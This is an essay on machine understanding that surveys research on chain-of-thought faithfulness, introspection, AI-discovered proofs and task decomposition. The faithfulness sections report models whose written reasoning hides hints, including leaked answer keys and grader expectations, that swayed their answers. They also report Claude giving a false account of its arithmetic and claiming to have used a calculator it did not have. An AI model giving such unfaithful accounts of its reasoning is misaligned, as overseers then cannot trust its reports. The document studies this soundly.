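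The pattern of a model's failures can reveal much more than its score. Suppose three models each decode half of a set of shift ciphers. The first succeeds with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and almost never with others, so it has probably learned those ciphers one by one. The second does equally well with every shift but gets worse as the messages get longer, as we would expect from a general method with occasional slips. The third also handles every shift but turns unlikely sentences into likely ones, so its method is probably general, with interference from its tendency to produce likely text. Only the first model's failures give us reason to doubt that it has a general method.

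## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Mitchell's group had to ask models which rule they had followed, but a reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers. Reading those steps seems like an easy way to find out whether the model worked a problem out or matched it to a familiar one. Many researchers use them this way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025; CoT stands for "chain of thought") estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built such steps into their models or data, 244 also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

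Writing out steps improves models' answers on many reasoning tasks, but this doesn't show that the steps describe how the model reached its answer. A pupil who finds an answer in the back of the book can then write a correct derivation that played no part in finding it. Doodling may help someone think, but nobody could read the solution off the doodles. Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it accurately describes what determined the answer.

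### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, also explains how it added 36 and 59. The model answered 95 without writing any steps. It used two routes in parallel. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and got about 92. The other used only the last digits. The model had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

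When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers had found a different method inside the model.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without any such guide. If so, the two skills developed separately, and the model could have given its false explanation without intending to deceive. Other models may also add in ways that nobody teaches. In *a geometric calculator*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models, describes a model that computes the last digit of 6 + 8 separately from whether the sum is even and what remainder it leaves when divided by 5.

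In the addition case, Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the case is evidence about self-reports rather than reasoning traces. The same researchers examined steps written before an answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that step, and its internal activity showed it computing the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily compute, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation, though their method could have missed one.

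In another version, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model divided the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and presented this as a step towards the answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the written steps changed to match. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion did not change the final answer.

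### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can also test traces without looking inside a model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sets of similar questions that differed in something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the right answer to every worked example was option A. The irrelevant feature changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the traces. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the written steps therefore can't have been the whole cause of the answers.

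Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied a similar test to reasoning models. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint had apparently changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

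Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The rate of disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model made little difference. It also varied with the hint:

| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Changes where the trace acknowledged it |
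|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | about 11% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | about 34% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this option as correct | about 26% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | about 47% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | about 54% | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 74.8% of the time in this study, almost twice the rate in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as disclosure. A second way of classifying the same traces gave a rate of 94.8%. So no single figure represents how often a model's traces are faithful, but every version of the test found influences that some traces left out.

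Some of the apparent omissions may be coincidences. If a model drops its first answer for an unrelated reason, three options remain, so it will pick the hinted one about a third of the time. Its trace would then be accurate without mentioning the hint. Coincidences should make up a larger share of the cases when a hint rarely works, which may explain part of the low figure for the earlier conversation.

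An omission also differs from a false step. Suppose a trace rules out two options on chemical grounds, and the professor's opinion, which the trace doesn't mention, then decides between the other two. The chemistry may still accurately describe part of the process. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this kind of incompleteness explains some of the apparent unfaithfulness. Incompleteness can't explain the cosine of 0.8, which the model presented as the result of a calculation.

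Written reasoning can also mislead without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when someone swaps the names in the question. At least one of those arguments is wrong, and something other than the arguments probably determined the answers. Reasoning models also did this, though less often than other models.

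A reader who sees only the final answer learns even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched 10,506 hint-following responses for words related to the hint, such as "professor". The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of responses, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A word search doesn't show whether the model accepted or dismissed the professor's opinion in its trace, so these figures don't measure how honestly the model described the hint's influence.

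### Steps written after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a trace at which the model's answer is settled. They compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished traces. First, they trained a probe on the model's internal activity. Second, they cut the trace short and made the model answer immediately. Third, they gave the unfinished trace to a different model and asked whether the trace had reached a conclusion yet.

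On questions that mainly required recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the outside reader became accurate only much later. The models kept writing as if they were still deciding. On harder, graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, as we would expect if the model was working out its answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS showed a weaker version of the same contrast between easy and hard questions.

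Whether a question needs written steps also depends on the model, since a large model may recall an answer that a small one has to work out. On the recall questions, the probe did well from the start of the trace on the full DeepSeek-R1. On a version with 1.5 billion parameters, it began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when a trace changed direction, for instance by going back on a step or announcing a sudden realisation. These appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the model's expected answer, which suggests they aren't just a manner of speaking. Results were mixed on whether the written and internal changes happened at the same moment.

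### Models trained on irrelevant steps

If written steps help a model because they spell out a sound method, training it on wrong steps should hurt its performance. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included logs from A*, a standard search algorithm. Each log listed the squares A* considered, with each square's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. The rules of A* are exact, so the researchers could check every line of the logs the models wrote.

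They trained one model on mazes and solutions alone, and a second on mazes with the correct logs. For a third, they swapped the logs so that each maze kept its own correct solution but came with the log for an unrelated maze. They then tested the models on new mazes of the same kind and on cave-like mazes, which none of them had trained on.

| Training examples | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, cave-like maze |
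|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct logs and solutions | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Swapped logs and solutions | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log for the maze it was given, yet it solved slightly more mazes than the model trained on correct logs. Logs were also less reliable in a separate test of mazes longer than any in training, where only 51.8% of the correct solutions came with a valid log.

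Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions didn't make valid logs more common. For a model trained on correct logs for a different type of maze, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward didn't depend on the log, so nothing in the training favoured a valid one.

These results make up much of the case against calling such text thought. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that words like "hmm" and "aha" may only imitate how people write when they solve problems. They think a trace may happen to make sense, but users can't rely on it and should check the answer itself. In their view, a trace may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely, even if it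 means nothing to a reader. They also warn that readable traces lead people to trust wrong answers.

They go too far when they say that "aha" can't mark a change of internal state because models have no such state. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* detected internal states that change as a trace goes on. The maze results show only that the logs were invalid as records of A*. A model might still use them to store information in its own form, though this wouldn't help a reader. The main experiments also used networks of about 380 million parameters that had never learned a human language. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely consistent results when they fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters, but they still trained it on mazes rather than the varied problems that developers use.

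### When a model needs the steps

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objects that the hints in the Anthropic experiments were too easy, since a model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything about it. So METR gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, which is very hard to guess.

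METR examined 21,272 traces in which the clue was too complicated to use without written steps. Only three plausibly left out both the working and any mention of the clue. Traces still often didn't state that the model was using a clue. In an example METR made up, a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace is wrong about where the sum came from but shows the calculation accurately, and METR counts it as faithful in a relaxed sense.

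Another model, given only the problem, the trace and the answer, detected 99.3% of the cases in which a clue had been used and correctly ruled out clue use in 96.2% of the traces written without one. METR had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to use clues reliably, and acknowledges that the prompt could have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

The maze models also needed their logs, since they solved few mazes without them, but the logs were useless to a reader. So a model may need to write something even if the writing makes no sense. Unlike the maze models, METR's models had first learned ordinary language, in which "54 + 4,002" already stands for a sum. It is plausible that such models use readable steps because they learned them from people, and that training on answers alone could gradually weaken the connection between the steps and their ordinary meaning.

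Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a written step by changing that step. Young describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task, which is consistent with a difference between recalling a fact and working something out.

People's explanations aren't fully faithful either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. The result closely resembles those of the hint experiments. It shows that a false explanation doesn't prove the absence of thought, but the similarity is no reason to believe the explanation.

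### Can a model report its own internal states?

Claude's account of its addition was wrong, but a model might be able to report other things about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a test in which researchers add the vector for a concept to a model's internal activity, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model about it. Models could sometimes report the added concept accurately, but at other times they make up claims about their own states.

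*Latent Introspection* (2026) defines "introspection" as a report that is caused by the state it describes and that nobody could produce from the text alone. This definition doesn't require consciousness or a separate faculty for watching one's own mind.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or planted nothing. The model had to name the position or answer "none". Guessing a position would be right 10% of the time, and the three small models averaged 44%, 54% and 66%. Gemma-3-12B found the position 84% of the time when the positions were labelled with digits in the usual order, but only 39% when the labels were number words in random order. When the labels were shuffled digits and nothing was planted, LLaMA-3.1-8B still reported a planted concept in 87% of trials. The researchers also chose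 the concepts that the models located best, so the averages would probably be lower for concepts in general.

The reports did depend on the planted change. Zou and colleagues found one small group of attention heads (the units that carry out attention) that affected whether the model reported a change, and another that affected which position it named. When they redirected the second group to a different position, the model most often named that position. Random changes of the same size didn't produce correct reports, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the change.

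Critics reply that a model may only be detecting that something is unusual, as a smoke alarm does, without monitoring its own states. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the change causes the report. They are right under the definition in *Latent Introspection*, but someone who requires a dedicated capacity for self-monitoring can accept the same results and still say that none has been found. Locating a planted concept is much simpler than describing a calculation, so a model's success at the first is little reason to trust its descriptions of its calculations.

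### What a reader can infer from a trace

A model's written reasoning can justify its answer even though it may not show how the model reached it. Suppose someone asks an assistant which of two loans costs less, and mentions that their brother recommends the second. In its written reasoning, the assistant calculates that the first costs £200 a month for 48 months, or £9,600, and the second £230 a month for 40 months, or £9,200. It recommends the second. The user can check the sums, and if they are right, the second loan is cheaper even if the model chose it because of the brother's recommendation.

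The user can't infer that the brother's opinion made no difference just because it doesn't appear in the trace. To find out, they could ask again without mentioning him, or say that he prefers the first loan. A statement in the trace that his recommendation settled the matter would be much better evidence that he influenced the answer than the lack of any mention is that he didn't. The user may also be reading only a summary of the trace, which can leave out more. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the original text.

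Here the sums are simple enough that a large model might reach an answer before writing them down. If the comparison involved changing interest rates, fees and early repayments over 25 years, the model would be more likely to need the written figures, and an error in one of them would be more likely to explain a wrong answer. But if the user had asked which of two lenders seemed more trustworthy, there would be no sum to check, and persuasive written reasoning would be weak evidence that the recommendation was right or that the model had reached it that way.

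## Does solving open problems in mathematics show understanding?

In 2026, language models solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often with guidance from mathematicians. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers from their training text. Anyone can also check a proof without relying on the model's account of how it found it.

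The first problem was how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points. Four points give four such pairs at the corners of a square with one-unit sides, but five at the corners of two one-unit equilateral triangles that share a side. A 10 × 10 grid with one-unit spacing gives 180. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only very slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the result as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

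### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) turns (1, 2) into (5, 2). Another polynomial map undoes it by taking (u, v) back to (u − v², v).

A map's Jacobian at a point is a number, computed from its derivatives, that roughly measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space there. If it isn't zero, no two inputs very close to that point have the same output. For the map above, the Jacobian is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial map's Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. In other words, if such a map always gives nearby inputs different outputs, it would give distant inputs different outputs too.

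To refute this, someone had to find a polynomial map whose Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, but which gives the same output for two different inputs. No map could undo it, because the output wouldn't determine which input to go back to. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced such a map for three variables:

first output = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

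second output = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third output = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If x and y are 0 and z is −1/4, the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. Now take x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2. Then 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the outputs are:

first: −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

second: −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

third: 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different inputs therefore have the same output. The Jacobian takes longer to work out by hand, but the calculation is routine and gives −2 everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The paper reports that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

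Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why the map looks like a "massive miracle". It has degree seven, so its longest products multiply seven variables, counting repeats. The Jacobian of such a map could have 1,329 terms containing a variable, and all of them have to cancel. A general degree-seven map in three variables has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of its three outputs. Because there are so many more conditions than coefficients, Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would find a solution.

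This is good evidence against blind trial and error, but it doesn't rule out a search that used some structure. Mathematicians soon found a structure that explains the example. The polynomial (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor. A map that multiplies a linear factor by a quadratic one can therefore have three inputs with the same output. But if the two factors share no root and you change them only slightly, you can still tell which root belongs to the linear one, so nearby inputs stay distinct. This idea still has to fit into three ordinary variables, and Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why it does. The formula alone doesn't show whether the model used this idea or found the formula some other way.

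The model is very unlikely to have copied the map, because anyone who came across it in an obscure document could have checked it in minutes and become famous. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude about the counterexample a couple of days after the announcement. Claude insisted that nobody had found one.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

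The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, which collects OpenAI's figures, about 10,000 copies of an internal model worked on the problem at once. The copies could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Live Science reported that the work took them 88 hours.

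OpenAI wrote its proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results hours earlier (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge had been extending a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections that the existing flow amplifies. In a post that day, Tao (2026) said that Buckmaster and Alpöge's arguments contained significant AI input, and that the two had spent weeks reworking them before they had to release them early.

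Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, people made one of the most important choices by picking the method, but the agents still had to find a proof that nobody had published.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result that involves no outside force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily, as they did in a similar proof with Matei Coiculescu for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

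### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. If each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, you would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate never gets much larger than the square root of the number you count up to, which is 1,000 for a million.

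Alpöge worked with an internal Anthropic model and published 17 million lines of Lean without a paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A Lean proof states every step, and a small program called a kernel accepts it only if each step follows from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four things to check in any such proof by an AI, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this one passed them all:

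- The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement, and not a similar-looking one. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, and two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

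The last check matters because Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, as Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks on the proof's 175,187 modules. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took under half an hour to check the whole proof.

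People contributed a great deal to finding the proof. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge, an expert in the field, guided Claude repeatedly over months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A 940-page draft proof by a human rival, Alessandro Masullo, became public the same day. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

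OpenAI's models had much less guidance on the hundreds of results the company released in October. Quanta counted 377 and said most came from a single prompt, while Williams puts the number of significant results at 706. These results are less famous but better evidence of what a model can do without an expert choosing its direction. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the strictest checks on many of them.

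### The argument from performance

The title of Aaronson's post is a joke about the phrase "stochastic parrots", and he added a note saying so after many readers took it seriously. Many people find the argument behind the joke compelling. If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would readily say they understood a lot of mathematics, so a model that does the same work should get the same credit unless the critic can say what else is missing.

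In a comment in *Nature* on 2 February 2026, before any of these results, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors had argued for the broader claim that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They thought the same kind of evidence should count for machines as for other people, whom we credit with intelligence because of what they say and do, without examining their brains.

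The results refute the copying claim for these cases. They also count against the idea that a system trained on text can do only simple things with it. Bender can still call a new proof a remix because it combines definitions and rules that people wrote, but every proof by a mathematician does that too.

Someone who proves a hard theorem can nearly always do easier things too, such as explain the main idea or say which assumptions the proof needs. We credit them with understanding partly because we expect these abilities to come together. A model may have one without the others, just as defining a rhyme scheme correctly did not guarantee that a model could complete a poem. A model's proof is therefore direct evidence that it can prove theorems, but weaker evidence that it has the other abilities we would expect from a person.

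### Could search and checking do it without understanding?

A program could write out every possible string of Lean code, shortest first, and run the checker on each. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of every statement Lean can prove, and nobody would say it understood any of them. A sceptic can argue that models do something similar, since they produce huge numbers of attempts and an automatic checker picks out the ones that work.

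The imaginary program would be useless in practice. With 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of only 100 characters, and the Riemann proof has 17 million lines. Even a very lucky search needs a way to pick promising steps from an enormous number of useless ones. People who think the model understands can say that this ability is what a good mathematician has.

But a large number of attempts does change what a success shows. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of finding a particular proof. If 10,000 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and the checker spares anyone from reading the failures. OpenAI's agents shared information within groups, so this calculation doesn't describe their attempts, but it shows why one announced proof is little evidence of how a typical attempt goes. To judge that, we would also need to know how many attempts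 failed and how. OpenAI had its model try all the open Millennium problems, along with other important ones.

Sceptics can also point to chess. Nesterov (2026) notes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that neural networks beat grandmasters, although nobody can look at the numbers inside them and say what insight about chess they use. But our inability to find an insight in a network doesn't show that it has none. Researchers didn't know how a small network did clock arithmetic until they analysed its inner workings and found that it used trigonometry.

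Lean's kernel checks proofs without understanding them. It accepts or rejects each step by its form, much like the person in the Chinese room, so a proof can be correct even if no person or program involved understood what a prime number is. But finding a proof also requires some way of telling which of the many permitted steps will help complete it. The sceptic has to explain how a model does that so well without representing anything about the problem.

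### Proofs that people can't follow

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) make a different objection in *After Math*. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which lets mathematicians grasp why something is true and use the ideas elsewhere. The two usually came together in the past because nobody could write a very complicated proof without first having some ideas that others could share. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not clearly a solution.

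In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede make the same case about the later result. It seems better to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis and that people don't yet understand the proof. If a proof had to be intelligible, a good textbook could change the hypothesis from unproved to proved, even though the argument had been valid all along. De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs provide certainty, so their disagreement is partly about the word "proof".

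A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Knowing whether water can blow up under idealised conditions would hardly change weather forecasts, so much of the problem's value lay in what mathematicians would learn by solving it. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a theorem of Bessis's that took only a few pages to prove once the definitions were right. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and inventing the concepts to express it. A list of theorems that a model has proved doesn't show whether it can do this.

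A readable proof may not solve the problem either. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's written proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its Lean proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but a reader can't assume that the written proof is correct or explains the theorem. This resembles the gap between a model's answer and its written reasoning.

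However, a model might understand a proof that gives people little insight, just as a mathematician might understand a proof perfectly and explain it badly. The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument from performance, though if the model couldn't explain the main ideas when asked, that would be some evidence against its understanding. The objection also applies to some results more than others. People had a good explanation of the Jacobian map within days, and Tao describes the Euler proof as readable by humans, while the Riemann proof exists only as code.

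Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, gives a working mathematician's view from just before OpenAI's October release. Idrissi uses models to suggest approaches, find counterexamples and attempt proofs, and says they have already changed the work but still need considerable supervision. A model may add an extra assumption to an otherwise sensible argument, and finding it takes expertise. Idrissi asks two or three other models to look for errors, but doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Each paragraph of their written mathematics can look reasonable while the text as a whole makes no progress, and Idrissi has seen little sign that they can build a theory. This is one person's experience with the models available then, but it fits the possibility that a model can prove a result without being able to explain it.

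### Which kinds of understanding the proofs support

The evidence is strongest for functional understanding of mathematics. The models used definitions and methods correctly on problems nobody had solved, which is a much harder test than new exam questions. Alpöge deserves some of the credit for the Riemann result, so it shows what an expert and a model can do together. The unit distance result and the October results suggest that models can also do a good deal with less guidance.

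Success in mathematics doesn't automatically extend to other subjects. Williams suggests that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits them unusually well because a checker can mark millions of attempts during training and catch mistakes afterwards. No comparable checker can test whether a seating plan will cause a family argument. The same models still fail some questions that most people find easy.

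The proofs are indirect evidence of representational understanding. A model that finds a map with 1,329 cancelling terms probably represents some of the structure that makes them cancel, since blind search would almost certainly fail. But these results came without any published study of what happened inside the models. How much this matters depends partly on what mathematical understanding is. An essay in the Boston Review describes philosophers who disagree about whether it means reconstructing the plan behind a proof or having the abilities to reason successfully. If it means having those abilities, the results already show a good deal of understanding. If it means reconstructing the plan, researchers would need to find the plan inside the model, or at least test whether the model could say which parts of its proof would still hold if someone changed an assumption.

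We can learn very little about grounded understanding from the proofs. Numbers can't be seen or touched, so lacking senses may not be a great handicap in number theory, but success there doesn't show that a model's word "coconut" is connected to coconuts. The proofs also don't show whether a model has conscious understanding. Mathematicians often describe a moment when a proof suddenly makes sense. Tom, who thinks that a being has to be amused to understand a joke, could say that a model has never had such a moment, and the 17 million lines of Lean can't settle the question because they would be equally valid either way.

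## Should a task be split into pieces that resemble familiar text?

Most people who use a language model want help with ordinary work, and the view that "it is only autocomplete" often leads to practical advice for them. If a model produces likely text, users should give it work for which the right answer is likely text. They can do this by splitting a task into steps whose correct output resembles text the model has often seen.

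In *The key insight for programming with LLMs effectively*, the programmer Matyáš Racek gives nearly this advice. Racek calls models "token prediction machines" and concludes that they do better on more predictable tasks. Converting a program from JavaScript to TypeScript, a closely related language, is more predictable than tracking down an obscure fault in an old program. Racek says the skill is to turn general tasks into predictable ones, for instance by listing the steps when asking for a test.

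*Make the Job Smaller*, a chapter of an online guide, recommends splitting for a different reason, which is that a model with more to attend to attends less to each thing. Its example is extracting common questions from a huge collection of support messages. According to the chapter, asking for all the questions at once works badly, and identifying the topics first and then processing the messages on one topic at a time works much better, but it offers no measurements. Explosion's *Against LLM maximalism* likewise criticises the habit of asking a model to do the whole task as directly as possible.

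McCoy and colleagues also advise care when the right output is improbable text. They compare a model's weaknesses to the back pain people get from walking on two legs with spines that evolved for walking on four.

The advice is to make steps both small and familiar, but a step can be one without the other. Moving one letter 12 places back in the alphabet is a small step but an unusual one. A complaint to an airline is very familiar text, even though it is long. If splitting a task helps, it could be because the steps are smaller or because they are more familiar.

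### Why written steps help

A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a long chain of calculations may not fit into the computation for one token. Suppose a ball is under cup 2 in a row of five, and a list of swaps begins "2 and 5, 1 and 2, 5 and 3". The ball moves to cup 5, stays there, then moves to cup 3. A model that has to answer immediately must track the ball through the whole list with a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. If it writes down the ball's position after every swap, each step needs only the last position and the next swap.

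Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps help. If a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, a transformer that answers at once can't solve every problem of this kind for lists of any length. Written steps barely help if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which allows about 10 steps for 1,000 tokens. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can track any process that, like the cup game, moves between a fixed set of states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of that length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result, that written steps let a transformer with few layers solve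 step-by-step problems that would otherwise need more layers as they got longer.

These proofs show what some idealised transformer could do, but training might never find the right weights. They also don't specify who chooses the steps, so a reasoning model that writes its own trace gets the extra computation without the user splitting the task.

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) found another reason in the training text. Its example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages directly connect France with its capital's climate. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can use two common connections instead of a rare one.

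The same works for probabilities. Suppose a model's training text covers clouds and rain, and rain and traffic, but never clouds and traffic. It rains on 40% of cloudy mornings, and there are traffic jams on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones. If clouds affect traffic only through rain, the chance of a jam on a cloudy morning is:

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

Prystawski and colleagues tested this on transformers trained from scratch on artificial data. They built networks of 100 variables that influenced one another, showed the models only some of the variables at a time, and never showed certain pairs together. When each example covered a cluster of neighbouring variables, the models estimated the relations between those pairs more accurately by going through the variables in between. This didn't help when the examples weren't clustered.

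This is good evidence for splitting a task into familiar steps, since only the individual links were familiar, not the whole chain. But models that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as models that were given the ideal ones, so they didn't need someone else to find the links.

### Early evidence from multiplication

In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google introduced least-to-most prompting, in which a model lists simpler subproblems and then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. On a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, a version of GPT-3 scored at least 99% with this method, compared with 16% when it only wrote out its reasoning. Decomposed prompting, from the same year, uses a separate prompt for each kind of subproblem and ordinary programs to solve some of them.

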